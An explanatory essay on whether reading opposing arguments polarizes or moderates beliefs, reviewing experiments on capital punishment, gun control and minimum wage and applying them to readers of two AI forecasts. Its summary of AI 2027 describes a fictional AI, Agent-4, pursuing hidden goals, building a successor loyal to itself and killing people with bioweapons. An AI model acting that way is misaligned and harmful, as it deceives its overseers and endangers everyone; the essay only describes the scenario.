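# Whether reading opposing narratives polarizes or moderates beliefs, and what this implies for rival AI scenarios

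## What it means for beliefs to polarize or moderate

Psychologists call it belief polarization when people who disagree see the same material and end up further apart, each more convinced of their original view. Moderation is the opposite, when they end up closer together. Researchers have studied both since the 1970s, on subjects such as capital punishment and gun control. People often recommend reading the other side as a remedy for disagreement, which can only work where it usually moderates beliefs.

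Two forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI), both published in April 2025, provide an example. *AI 2027* is a long story that ends with AI systems killing nearly everyone. *AI as Normal Technology* is an essay that predicts people will keep control of AI. Someone who reads the first and then the second may end up more worried, less worried or about as worried as before. A second reader who started with the opposite opinion may move in the same direction or the opposite one.

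A takeover scenario is a detailed, dated story in which AI systems come to control the world against human wishes. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, that uses its AI systems to speed up AI research. By September 2027 its newest system, Agent-4, does this research better than any human, but its goals differ from those OpenBrain intended. The safety team finds circumstantial evidence of the mismatch, but a committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, which then designs a successor to serve Agent-4's goals. In mid-2030 the AI then in control releases biological weapons. In a second ending, which branches off at the committee's decision, humans stay in charge. The authors are Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher; Eli Lifland, a forecaster; Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, who come from AI policy and safety work; and the blogger Scott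 Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it engaging.

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so they allow for very large effects. They expect those effects to take decades, because inventing a method, building a product on it and getting organizations to change how they work can each happen only so fast. Electric dynamos had been in use for nearly forty years before the gains showed up in productivity figures, because factory owners first had to redesign their factories. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the usual concept of "superintelligence" incoherent. They think that auditing, monitoring, fail-safes and similar methods can keep AI under control, and that this work will make up a growing share of human jobs. They call this the median outcome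 and attach no probabilities to it.

A counter-scenario is a text that answers a takeover scenario by describing a different AI future. *AI as Normal Technology* fits that definition loosely, because it has no dated plot and came out two weeks after *AI 2027* by coincidence, as Narayanan and Kapoor explain in their newsletter of the same name. It still works as a reply for someone who reads it after *AI 2027*.

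### Five outcomes for two readers

Describing what the reading does to anyone requires a claim that both readers can put a number on. Take the claim that AI systems will seize control of the world before 2050. A worried reader gives it 60 percent and a doubtful reader 10 percent, and both then read the essay, which is an argument for a lower figure. With invented numbers, the possible outcomes look like this:

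| Outcome | Worried reader | Doubtful reader | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polarization | 60% → 70% | 10% → 5% | 50 → 65 |
| Moderation | 60% → 45% | 10% → 15% | 50 → 30 |
| Parallel updating | 60% → 55% | 10% → 5% | 50 → 50 |
| Backfire in the worried reader | 60% → 70% | 10% → 10% | 50 → 60 |
| No change | 60% → 60% | 10% → 10% | 50 → 50 |

Polarization requires each reader to move further towards their own side. The formal definition in *Belief patterns with information processing* (2024) also requires that readers update in opposite directions and that their attitudes diverge. A gap that widens because one reader moves faster than the other in the same direction does not count as polarization.

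Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, express the opposite-directions part as an inequality. Write P(H) for a person's belief in the claim H before seeing the material D, and P(H|D) for the belief afterwards. Persons A and B update in contrary directions when

[P_A(H|D) − P_A(H)] × [P_B(H|D) − P_B(H)] < 0.

The product of the two readers' changes in belief is negative only if one belief rises and the other falls. This can happen when the readers move closer together or further apart, so we need their starting positions to tell which occurred. Which side a reader is on depends on the other reader's belief. For example, two readers who put the probability of a takeover at 5 and 40 percent both think it unlikely, but they still diverge if the first drops to 2 percent and the second rises to 48 percent.

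In parallel updating, readers with opposing views move in the same direction by similar amounts, so the gap between them stays about the same. In Yale Alumni Magazine's *Don't argue, just talk data*, the political scientist Alexander Coppock gives the example of free school lunches. Supporters and opponents who learn that the lunches reduce the dropout rate both come to favour the policy more, but they still disagree. Jern and his co-authors use the term more broadly, for any two movements in the same direction, whatever their size.

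The backfire effect occurs when a message or correction makes someone believe the opposite of what it claims more strongly than if they had never seen it. In the table, the worried reader's rise to 70 percent would be a backfire in the polarization row too, because the essay is an argument for a lower number. But the story and the essay together have no single direction, so two people who read both can polarize without either text having backfired.

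Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that there is a middle ground between their view and that of *AI 2027*. They argue that each is a coherent account of how technology affects society, so a reader who mixes parts of both may end up with an inconsistent view. This is a good objection to blended forecasts, but not to moderating one's probabilities. A reader who puts the chance of an AI takeover at 35 percent can think that one of the two accounts is right and be unsure which.

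### Bayes' rule, and two ways to measure a gap

Bayes' rule is the usual standard for how far evidence should move a belief. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A belief of 10 percent is 0.1/0.9, or odds of 1 to 9. The rule is then a single multiplication:

odds after = likelihood ratio × odds before.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 raises confidence in the claim, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

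Suppose the doubtful reader reads *AI 2027* first and judges that informed people would be three times as likely to produce a scenario this well worked out if the world were heading for a takeover as if it were not. The reader's odds of a takeover rise from 1/9 to 3/9, so their belief rises from 10 to 25 percent. The events in the scenario are fiction, so the evidence is the existence of such a text and the quality of its arguments. A reader who thinks good writers could produce an equally gripping story in either world will use a ratio close to 1 and barely change their belief.

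Suppose both readers start again from 60 and 10 percent, read only the essay, and agree that its likelihood ratio is one third. The worried reader's odds fall from 1.5 to 0.5, a probability of 33 percent. The doubtful reader's odds fall from 1/9 to 1/27, a probability of just under 4 percent. The gap shrinks from 50 points to about 30, which looks like substantial moderation even though both readers gave the essay the same weight.

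A shared likelihood ratio shifts every reader's log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) by the same amount, wherever they began, because taking logarithms turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition. With natural logarithms, the worried reader goes from 0.41 to −0.69 and the doubtful reader from −2.20 to −3.30, so the gap stays at 2.60. Measured in percentage points, the gap can also grow when readers agree about the evidence. If both had read *AI 2027* instead and agreed on a ratio of 3, they would have ended at 82 and 25 percent, and the gap would have grown from 50 to 57 points.

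The choice of scale matters most when one side gives very low probabilities. Suppose a sceptic stays at 0.1 percent while a worried reader moves from 20 percent to 10. The gap between them halves in percentage points, from 19.9 to 9.9, but shrinks by only about 15 percent in log-odds, from about 5.5 to 4.7. The better scale depends on the purpose. Expected losses are proportional to probability, so a fall from 20 to 10 percent is a large change for a government deciding how much to spend on prevention. Log-odds are better for judging whether two people have come to interpret the evidence in the same way.

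The rule allows two readers to use different ratios. If they use the same ratio, their beliefs must move in the same direction, which Jern and colleagues point out rules out convergence from opposite directions as well as divergence. Two readers whose beliefs move toward each other, one falling and the other rising, have therefore interpreted the text differently, just as two who diverge have, so moderation is not in itself a sign of better reasoning.

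### What the questions measure

The beliefs discussed so far are factual ones, meaning views about whether something is true or will happen. Even factual beliefs need careful wording. *AI 2027* is named after the single year its team thought most likely for artificial general intelligence, but a note added in November 2025 by its publisher, the AI Futures Project, says the team's median dates were somewhat later. A reader could accept 2027 as the most likely year and still reject the later medians. In AXRP's podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland described a trade-off between detail and likelihood, since vaguer statements are more likely to be true. Belief in the particular story therefore has to be measured separately from belief that some kind of takeover will happen. The two teams also disagree about which questions are worth asking. Kokotajlo's side has pressed Narayanan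 and Kapoor to say what the world will look like in 2035 or 2045, and they reply that forecasting by scenario makes sense only within the other worldview. Researchers who want to compare readers of the two texts have to write their own question.

A policy attitude is a view about what should be done, and it depends on values and several factual beliefs. In the much-cited 1979 experiment on capital punishment, whether executions deter murder is a separate question from whether to support them. *AI as Normal Technology* and *AI 2027* likewise bear on AI policy indirectly, through factual beliefs. *Bayesian Polarization* (2025) models beliefs separately from the positions people base on them, and shows that beliefs can polarize while positions do not, when the beliefs matter only in combination. Suppose two people would support a halt to AI development only if AI were both about to become very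 powerful and hard to control. They can disagree sharply about the first condition and still both oppose the halt, because neither accepts the second. Narayanan and Kapoor consider common ground on policy more important than agreement in beliefs.

Confidence can mean either how far a person's answer is from 50 percent or how firmly they hold that answer, and the two are easy to confuse. For the first, *How Convincing Is a Crowd?* uses a scale from 0 to 100 and distinguishes between people who cross the midpoint, going from disbelieving a claim to believing it, and people who only become less certain of their original view. By that standard, someone who falls from 90 to 60 has moved a lot but has not changed their mind. The AI Futures Project expresses the second kind of confidence when it gives a central guess for how quickly AI would go from doing most of a research engineer's job to outdoing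 humans at everything, and adds that the true pace could plausibly be about five times slower or faster. Readers also differ in how firmly they hold their estimates. If a person stays at 10 percent but becomes much surer of it, a survey will show "no change", though the next argument will probably move them less.

The last kind of question is about affective polarization, which is dislike of people on the other side rather than disagreement with their views. It can rise or fall without any change in the probabilities people assign to events. Narayanan and Kapoor think Alexander's published response to their essay mostly talks past them, but they also call it a good-faith effort, and the two teams later wrote a joint essay. A survey of the two teams' factual beliefs would show a wide gap, but it would not measure how they regard each other.

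### Comparison with people who saw nothing

A backfire effect leaves a person further from the message than they would have been without it. A before-and-after figure shows how their answer changed, but not what it would have been without the message. Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, formalize the idea as "backlash" and specify how to measure it. In the general notation of experiments, the effect of a text on one person is Y(1) − Y(0), where Y(1) is their answer after reading it and Y(0) is the answer they would have given at the same moment had they not read it. Each person gives only one of these answers, so researchers estimate the other from a control group that answers the same questions at the same times but reads nothing, or something unrelated.

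Comparing readers' beliefs before and after an essay can give the wrong direction for its effect. Suppose a hundred worried readers average 60 percent, read *AI as Normal Technology*, and average 64 percent a week later, after alarming news about AI. Over the same week, a hundred similar people who never saw the essay go from 60 to 68. The essay lowered its readers' average by 4 points relative to this control group, even though they became more worried. If the readers had instead gone from 60 to 58 while the control group fell to 52, the essay would have backfired by 6 points, even though its readers became less worried.

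Claims of moderation need the same check. People who give an extreme answer in a first survey tend to give a less extreme one in the second, partly because some of them were guessing or misread the scale the first time. Two groups picked for their opposed and extreme answers will therefore move towards each other even if they read nothing between the surveys.

A control group helps only if its members resemble the readers, and people who choose to read the other side are unlikely to resemble people who decline. They may be more curious or already have doubts. Random assignment addresses this by using chance to decide who reads what. The groups are then alike on average, even in ways nobody measured. Any later difference between them reflects the effect of the text plus some chance variation, which shrinks as the groups grow.

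Random assignment gives an average effect, but an average of zero is compatible with worried readers moving up 5 points and doubtful readers moving down 5. To detect polarization, researchers have to estimate the effect separately for each group. They cannot randomly assign readers' prior beliefs, so if the two groups respond differently, the reason may be those beliefs or anything that goes along with them, such as education or trust in technology companies.

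## Laboratory studies that show both sides the same mixed evidence

### The 1979 capital punishment experiment

The best-known evidence that the same material can push opponents' views further apart is a Stanford University experiment that the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper published in 1979 as *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*. They surveyed 151 undergraduates in class, asking whether the students favoured the death penalty, thought it deterred crime, and thought the research supported their view. They then chose 48 students with strong, consistent answers, half of them for the death penalty and half against.

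Each student read about two studies that the experimenters had made up. One found that the death penalty deters murder, and the other found that it does not. One method was to compare neighbouring states with and without the death penalty, and the other was to compare states before and after they adopted it. Lord and his colleagues varied which finding came first and which method was paired with each finding, so a general preference for one method could not explain the results.

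In Guess and Coppock's account of the procedure, a student first saw a card that gave only the result of one study, and rated on a scale from −8 to 8 how far it had changed their views. A second card described the study's method and what critics had said about it. In the materials that Guess and Coppock later reused, for example, critics complain that a different ten pairs of states might have shown the opposite, and the researchers reply with a second set of pairs that shows much the same. The student then rated how well the study had been done and how convincing it was, wrote a short essay explaining those ratings, and again rated the change in their views. The student then repeated all these steps with the other study.

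Supporters of the death penalty rated the quality of the study that found deterrence at 1.5 on average and the other study at −1.6. Opponents thought both studies were poor, but rated the one that found deterrence much lower, at −2.1 compared with −0.3. Ratings of how convincing the studies were followed the same pattern. Lord and his colleagues called this biased assimilation, the tendency to judge evidence as better when it agrees with what one already believes.

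They also concluded that the students' attitudes had polarized. These are the average changes that students reported in their support for the death penalty:

| What the student had just read | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Result card only: it deters | +1.3 | +0.4 |
| Result card only: it does not deter | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Details and criticism of the study finding deterrence | +0.8 | −0.9 |
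| Details and criticism of the study finding none | +0.7 | −0.8 |
| Details and criticism, both studies combined | +1.5 | −1.7 |

After reading only a study's results, both groups moved towards the death penalty when the results favoured it and away from it when they did not. The groups moved in opposite directions only after reading the second card, which gave the study's details. Opponents who had just moved slightly towards the death penalty now reported that the same study had moved them against it, perhaps because the second card had given them criticisms to use.

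Even at the first stage, though, the two groups moved apart. Each shifted more in response to the result that supported its view, so the two cards together left supporters 0.6 points more in favour and opponents 0.5 points more against. Two people can therefore shift in the same direction after each piece of evidence and still end up further apart, if each gives more weight to the piece that supports their own view.

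All of these figures are the students' own reports of how far their views had moved. No replication that compared answers before and after reading has found the polarization.

### Arguing back

In *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, Edwards and Smith (1996) found in two experiments that people spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, tried harder to refute them, and judged them weaker than arguments that agreed with their beliefs.

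In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, the political scientists Taber and Lodge (2006) tested for polarization again. They found the 1979 evidence unconvincing because it relied on self-reported change, but they suspected that later attempts had failed to find polarization because the arguments were too mild to provoke readers. So they took arguments about gun control and affirmative action from real campaigning groups and political parties, and gave them to 126 students in one experiment and 136 in another. They measured attitudes before and after with six questions instead of one.

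Taber and Lodge asked students to put their feelings aside and rate the strength of four arguments for a policy and four against, and told them they would have to explain the controversy to other students. Students with strong views or good political knowledge still rated their own side's arguments as stronger. They also spent about 4 to 7 seconds (25 to 50 percent) longer on each opposing argument. In the second experiment, students who were asked to write down their thoughts commented more on the opposing arguments, and nearly all of those comments were hostile. Students with little knowledge and weak views showed little or no bias in their ratings.

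To test for polarization, Taber and Lodge fitted a line that predicted each student's later attitude from the earlier one. A slope of 1 means attitudes stayed as extreme as before, and a slope above 1 means they became more extreme on both sides. For the most knowledgeable third of students, the slope after rating the affirmative action arguments was 1.27, meaning their attitudes became about 27 percent more extreme. For gun control it was 1.15, with weaker statistical support. Random error in the earlier answers would pull the slope below 1, so noise is not a good explanation for slopes above 1.

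Taber and Lodge also found polarization in a second task, but that result has little bearing on what happens when both sides read the same thing. Students chose eight of sixteen arguments to read, knowing which group each came from, and the knowledgeable ones took 70 to 75 percent from their own side. If they became more extreme, it may be because they believed what they read.

The rating task is a better test, because everyone read all eight arguments. Coppock (2019), in a draft of the book *Persuasion in Parallel*, objects that Taber and Lodge did not randomly assign participants to receive information or not. Thinking hard about gun control for several minutes, or answering the same six questions twice, might make people more extreme whatever they read. The subgroups that polarized were also small, at around 40 students each.

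### Three experiments with comparison groups

Guess and Coppock designed their experiments to supply the missing comparison. Their formal definition of backlash, or backfire, covers evidence on either side of a question. Y(pos) is a person's answer after evidence for a policy, Y(neg) the answer after evidence against it, and Y(control) the answer after neither. The person backlashes if

Y(pos) − Y(control) < 0 or Y(neg) − Y(control) > 0.

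Guess and Coppock estimate each average effect separately for supporters and opponents. They point out that if a group's average moves against the evidence, at least some people in it backlashed, but a group whose average moves with the evidence could still include a minority who did.

The first experiment used a nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans in June 2016, about ten days after a mass shooting in Orlando, Florida. One group saw graphs from an invented article in which states with stricter gun laws had fewer gun accidents, assaults, homicides and suicides. A second group saw graphs showing the reverse, and a third saw no evidence.

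In the second experiment, 1,169 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, each watched two videos about the minimum wage. Both videos favoured raising it, both opposed raising it, or there was one of each, while a placebo group watched videos about the legal requirements. The third experiment reused the 1979 death penalty materials with 686 people from Mechanical Turk. Each person read two reports, each of which could show that executions deter crime, that they go with more crime, or that there is no clear pattern.

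The table gives some of the main estimates, adjusted for people's earlier answers or background. The gun control figures are comparisons with people who saw no evidence. The others are comparisons with people who saw one item from each side.

| Outcome | Material | Effect on supporters | Effect on opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for stricter gun laws | Graphs in favour | +1 percentage point | +2 points |
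| | Graphs against | −7 points | −3 points |
| Preferred minimum wage | Two videos in favour | +$1.40 | +$0.60 |
| | Two videos against | −$1.70 | −$0.70 |
| Belief that the death penalty deters (1–7 scale) | Two reports in favour | +0.24 | +0.62 |
| | Two reports against | −0.72 | −0.40 |

Every effect in the table is in the direction the material supported, although five of the twelve are not statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Across all outcomes in the three experiments, 23 of 24 estimates had the expected sign. The exception was a tiny effect among supporters of gun control on a combined index of specific policies.

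In the death penalty experiment, each side changed its views more in response to evidence it disagreed with than to evidence it agreed with, the opposite of what happened with the 1979 result cards. This may be partly because people who start near one end of a scale have more room to move towards the middle than further towards that end.

Beliefs also moved more evenly across the two sides than policy attitudes did. Changing the evidence from two reports against to two in favour raised belief in deterrence by about one point among both supporters and opponents of the death penalty. The same change raised support for the death penalty by 0.68 points among supporters but only 0.23 among opponents, perhaps because attitudes also depend on values.

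### Repeating the 1979 experiment exactly

In the third experiment, 118 people read one report for each side, the same design as in 1979. Guess and Coppock analysed the answers as Lord and his colleagues had and found the same pattern. Supporters of the death penalty rated the study that found deterrence 3.2 points higher for quality than the other study, and opponents rated it 2.8 points lower. After reading both reports in full, supporters reported moving 2.6 points towards the death penalty and opponents 3.1 points away from it. These shifts are nearly twice as large as the original ones, perhaps because people answered with online sliders.

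The one difference at the first stage was that the bare results no longer moved both groups' support for the death penalty in the same direction. After reading a card with evidence that it deters, opponents reported moving 0.4 points against it, whereas the Stanford opponents had moved 0.4 points towards it. On whether the death penalty deters, both groups still moved in the direction of each card, though hardly at all after the card that contradicted their view.

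Guess and Coppock accept the 1979 data but reject the conclusion. All 48 students read the same pair of studies, so there was no comparison group. The later experiment had one. Guess and Coppock estimate that belief in deterrence was 0.28 points higher among supporters who read one report for each side than among supporters who read two inconclusive reports. Among opponents, the difference was 0.30 points. Mixed evidence seems to have moved both groups in the same direction by about the same amount, although the estimate for supporters is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

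This comparison is also limited because everyone in the third experiment read something, and even two inconclusive reports might have affected people. But a polarizing effect of mixed evidence should still have appeared as a rise for supporters and a fall for opponents. Guess and Coppock add that comparing the groups that received different amounts of evidence leads to the same conclusion whether they use self-reported or measured change.

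They also looked for backlash in smaller groups, such as people with extreme attitudes and people of each party. They found one weak case. Among people who considered gun control unimportant, the graphs against gun control slightly raised support for it on the index of specific policies. This result is significant only at the lenient 10 percent level and does not survive a correction for the number of tests. Most theories of backlash also predict it among people who care a lot about the issue instead.

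One result from the minimum wage experiment is harder to dismiss. People who watched the older presenter from each side ended up with more widely spread preferences for the minimum wage than the placebo group, with a standard deviation of $4.28 against $2.77. Guess and Coppock note that backlash would widen the spread, but so would a video that moved everyone in the same direction, some a lot and others a little. Averages alone cannot separate these explanations.

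A later list of *Errata* corrects eight mistakes in the published article, including some wrong participant counts and a table that duplicated another. None of the corrections changes a conclusion. A separate notice corrects the standard deviations in the gun control experiment.

### Disliking evidence and still moving towards it

Biased ratings have held up much better than polarization. They appeared in 1979, in the exact replication and in Taber and Lodge's experiments, and people on both sides of politics produce them. *At Least Bias is Bipartisan* (Ditto et al., 2018) compares liberals and conservatives in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. It treats biased evaluation of information as the most typical form of partisan bias. Other forms include choosing congenial sources and remembering congenial facts. People who show the kind of bias it studies are generally unaware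 that their political loyalties have affected their judgment.

People can think a study is bad and still change their views because of it, so researchers have to measure belief change separately from ratings of the study. In the death penalty experiment, people thought poorly of the reports they disagreed with, but their views still moved towards those reports' findings.

Coppock uses invented numbers to show how people could rate studies in a biased way without wanting to protect a belief. In the example, a climate sceptic thinks that only 5 percent of studies are good. The sceptic also thinks that a good study has a 1 percent chance of concluding that climate change is real, and that a poor one has a 95 percent chance. By Bayes' rule, a study that reaches this conclusion has about a 0.05 percent chance of being good, while one that calls climate change a hoax has a 51 percent chance of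 being good. The sceptic calculates correctly from assumptions that are badly wrong.

A sceptic can hold such a low opinion of a report and still learn a little from it. In another of Coppock's examples, sceptics give climate change a 1 percent chance of being real. They think there is a 99 percent chance that scientists would report warming if it were real, and a 98 percent chance if it were not. After reading such a report, they should raise their estimate to 1.01 percent. This change is in the direction of the evidence but far too small for a survey to detect.

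### How general parallel updating is

Coppock (2021), a later draft of *Persuasion in Parallel*, extends the argument to 23 survey experiments on subjects such as immigration, free trade and drone strikes. Each experiment gave some people facts or arguments about a policy and gave others none. Coppock's main claim is that parallel updating is the norm for people of all kinds. An opinion article, a video or a short summary of research typically shifts opinions by about 5 percentage points, or a tenth of a standard deviation. None of the experiments showed backlash. Coppock accepts that it has probably happened elsewhere, but thinks it is rare.

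On average, the effects fade to between a third and a half of their original size after ten days. Coppock measured opinions again after 30 days in only one study, and found no further decline after day 10.

One of the experiments used a 1,000-word newspaper article by Senator Rand Paul, a Republican, arguing for a flat income tax. On Mechanical Turk, it raised support on a seven-point scale by 1.13 points among Republicans and 0.54 points among Democrats. In a separate sample of people who worked in or near policymaking, the figures were 0.52 and 0.29. Both parties moved towards the senator's position in both samples, so neither polarized in the strict sense. But on Mechanical Turk, Republicans' support was already more than a point higher than Democrats', and reading the article increased that disagreement by more than half a point. Coppock counts this as persuasion in parallel.

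The claim also leaves out group cues, which are messages about who supports a position and which Coppock separates from arguments and facts. When people learn that Republicans in Congress back a bill, Republicans usually come to favour it more and Democrats less. Real messages often combine arguments with cues, as the senator's article did, and Coppock acknowledges that the two can be hard to separate. The same difficulty would arise with AI scenarios. A reader who knows that a former OpenAI researcher helped to write *AI 2027* may be reacting partly to the authors' reputation, which could push admirers and critics in opposite directions even if the arguments alone would not.

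Long-run opinion polls show groups moving in the same direction on some issues and apart on others. Between 2001 and 2019, support for same-sex marriage rose in all 25 groups of Americans that the Pew Research Center tracked, including Republicans and white evangelical Protestants. On abortion, Democrats and Republicans held nearly the same average views in the 1970s and 1980s but have since moved in opposite directions. Coppock suggests that persuasive messages may have been more common on same-sex marriage and party cues more common on abortion. People may also have changed party to match their views on abortion, which would separate the party averages even if nobody changed their mind about the issue.

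The experiments mostly concern American policy questions and use short texts or videos, while *AI 2027* is a long story about events that have not happened. Coppock's evidence on messages that present both sides comes from three experiments, about capital punishment, free trade and the Patriot Act, an American anti-terrorism law. Participants read what the experimenters gave them, but people at home can avoid the other side. Guess and Coppock suspect that evidence could still polarize people where the two sides routinely insult each other, because readers may stop trusting anything from their opponents.

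## Asking people whether they changed their minds, and measuring it

Researchers have two ways to find out whether a text changed someone's mind. They can ask the person afterwards how far their view moved (self-reported change), as Lord, Ross and Lepper did in 1979, or they can ask for the person's view before and after reading and take the difference (measured change). The same person can show a clear change by one method and none by the other, and the best-known evidence for polarization consists of self-reports.

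*Asking About Attitude Change* (Graham and Coppock, 2021) points out that to say whether a text made them more or less supportive of a policy, people have to work out what they think now, what they would think if they had not read it, and which of the two is higher. They have to report the sign of the text's effect on them, Y(1) − Y(0). To measure a change, researchers only need people to say what they think before and after reading. A measured change does not depend on anyone's memory or imagination, though researchers still need a control group to interpret it.

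### Experiments that measured opinions before and after

Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993), in *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon*, ran four studies with essays on capital punishment and affirmative action. People judged the essays in line with their existing views, and those who did so more strongly tended to report more change. On capital punishment, people reported moving apart, especially if their views were extreme to begin with. When the researchers compared answers from before and after the reading, they found no polarization. On affirmative action, people did not report polarization either.

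Miller and his colleagues also looked for effects on behaviour. People who said they had become more extreme did not go on to write especially strong essays of their own, as they should have if they really had become more extreme. But people who said they had become less extreme wrote relatively weak essays, so the self-reports did contain some information.

Gerber and Green (1999) report in *Misperceptions About Perceptual Bias* that Munro and Ditto found the same difference between reported and measured change in 1997. In two experiments, people read scientific evidence that supported or contradicted stereotypes about homosexuals. Prejudiced and unprejudiced readers reported that their beliefs had moved in opposite directions, but their answers before and after reading showed no polarization.

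Corner, Whitmarsh and Xenias (2012), in *Uncertainty, scepticism and attitudes towards climate change*, had people read two newspaper editorials that made opposing claims about whether climate change is real and serious. This material is closer to the essays people read about AI. The researchers measured scepticism before and after the reading. Readers judged the editorials in line with their existing views, but their attitudes did not polarize.

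Guess and Coppock list these studies among five sets of replications, none of which found polarization in before-and-after answers. Gerber and Green name three other experiments that suggest polarization. One, by Pomerantz and colleagues in 1995, found measured polarization over capital punishment. In another, from 1975, Batson gave people an invented report of archaeological evidence against the Resurrection. Among those who accepted it as factual, 11 Christians became somewhat firmer in their faith and 8 nonbelievers became more sceptical.

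The third, by Liberman and Chaiken in 1992, compared women who drank coffee with women who did not, after both read that coffee causes a breast disease. Both groups became more convinced, the nondrinkers more so. Even nondrinkers who read evidence against the link became more convinced of it. The two groups had started with roughly equal beliefs, so this is weak evidence about people who already disagree. These results, and the more extreme attitudes that Taber and Lodge measured among knowledgeable students, show that measured polarization sometimes occurs, but they do not support the idea that it is the usual response to mixed evidence.

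### Forming a view and becoming extreme

Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, argue that researchers had been using "polarization" for two kinds of change. Some people move from a moderate position to an extreme one, which Kuhn and Lao consider genuine polarization. Others move from a neutral position to a moderate one, which they call "articulating a position". They found that genuine polarization does follow exposure to mixed evidence, but infrequently.

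For example, suppose two people who have never thought much about the death penalty both answer 4 on a seven-point scale. After an hour with the evidence, one answers 5 and the other 3. The gap between them has grown by two points, and both would be right to report a change. But neither took a side at first or holds an extreme view now. Many readers of AI scenarios are probably in this position, because they have never put a number on the chance of a takeover. Once they think it over, their answer may be far from their initial guess, even if the text had little influence on it.

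Kuhn and Lao's data also suggest that such exercises work by getting people to think about the topic, and that new evidence adds little. If so, comparing readers with people who did nothing will make the effects of thinking look like effects of the text. A better comparison group would spend the same time thinking about the topic without reading anything.

Stating an opinion may itself make it more extreme. Brauer and colleagues (1995) found that when group discussion makes members' views more extreme, part of the shift comes from members repeating their own views. The effect was larger when the researchers told members to use each other's arguments. After reading each study, the 1979 students wrote an essay defending their ratings. People who argue about *AI 2027* online restate their views far more often, and others repeat those views back to them.

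### Why people report changes that measurements do not show

The explanation with the most direct evidence is that people use the question to say which side they're on. During Alabama's 2017 Senate race, a polling firm asked voters whether allegations of sexual misconduct made them more or less likely to support the Republican candidate, Roy Moore. Twenty-nine percent said more likely. Graham and Coppock think these voters meant that they supported Moore anyway. Psychologists use the term "response substitution" for answering the question you wanted to be asked instead of the one you were asked.

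Graham and Coppock tested this by asking some people how much they supported a politician or policy before asking whether a piece of information had changed their support. That way, anyone who only wanted to declare a position had already done so. This reduced the share who reported any change by 10 percentage points overall. The share fell by 13.5 points among Democrats and 7.9 among Republicans, but only 2.2 among independents, according to the *Errata* to their article. In one item, people read a list of provisions in President Trump's 2017 tax law. Of the Republicans asked straight away, 70 percent said the list made them more supportive of the law, compared with 30 percent of those who had first stated how much they supported it.

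Another item was about Tony Cornish, a little-known Republican state legislator whom a Democratic colleague accused of making sexual comments. Here Graham and Coppock could compare people's reports with an experiment in which only some people learned of the accusation.

| Method | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Asked whether the accusation changed their support | 87% less likely, 2% more likely | 24% less likely, 19% more likely |
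| Same question, after stating their support | 63% less likely, 2% more likely | 38% less likely, 9% more likely |
| Difference from people who were not told (7-point scale) | +0.02 | −2.01 |

In the experiment, the accusation reduced support for Cornish only among Republicans, whereas the first row suggests that it hurt him mostly among Democrats. Few Democrats probably supported him to begin with, so they may have answered "less likely" to express disapproval. In 12 of 20 such comparisons, the balance of "more" and "less" answers had the opposite sign to the experimental effect. Some of those mismatches may be due to chance, because eight of the items came from a survey of only 417 people.

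Response substitution fits part of the 1979 data. After reading the cards with details and criticism, supporters of the death penalty reported nearly the same shift in its favour whichever result they had read about, and opponents reported nearly the same shift against it. But after reading only the results, students reported different shifts depending on the finding, so they were not just declaring a position every time. The explanation also fails for one of Graham and Coppock's own items, a graph showing that murder rates follow similar trends in states with and without the death penalty. About a quarter of Republicans said the graph made them more supportive of the death penalty, and those who had first stated their position were just as likely to say so. Each group had only around 40 people, so this is only a hint that something else is involved.

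People asked whether they changed their minds may instead be judging the text. Someone who found one study convincing and the other shoddy could infer that they moved towards the convincing one. Miller and colleagues found that biased ratings correlated with reported change, which we would expect if people made this inference, but also if the ratings really had changed their minds. The inference would often be wrong, since people can rate a study poorly and still move towards its findings.

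Faulty memory is a less promising explanation. In the long-term studies that Graham and Coppock cite, people tended to remember their past attitudes as closer to their present ones than they were, which would make them report too little change. People can also err in the other direction, and they often exaggerate how much their personality has improved. But the 1979 students were reporting changes that had supposedly happened minutes earlier, so they had little time to forget.

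The remaining explanations concern flaws in measured change. A person who starts at 7 on a seven-point scale cannot go higher, whereas a question about change lets everyone report a shift in either direction. Epstein (2025) describes how a first answer away from the midpoint makes the second more likely to fall on the other side of it. Researchers who recruit people with strong views could therefore miss real polarization. Taber and Lodge combined six questions, which leaves more room to move, and did find more extreme attitudes. Their results give this explanation some support. But a ceiling cannot hide polarization among people with moderate views, who reported less of it in Miller and colleagues' study.

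People who answer the same question twice may also repeat their first answer to seem consistent, which could shrink the measured change. Guess and Coppock still found that videos moved people's preferred minimum wage, even though everyone had named a figure beforehand.

Finally, people who are asked how far their views have moved can easily guess that the researcher hopes to see a change. That guess could lead some of them to report a change that did not happen, but it gives supporters and opponents no reason to report moving in opposite directions.

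### What self-reports might capture

A self-report can be accurate about something the other question does not cover. The clearest candidate is confidence. Gerber and Green treat a belief as a best estimate with some uncertainty around it, which they express as a variance (the square of the standard deviation). If σ₀² is the variance of the belief and σ₁² the variance of a new piece of evidence, then by Bayes' rule

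variance afterwards = σ₀²σ₁² / (σ₀² + σ₁²).

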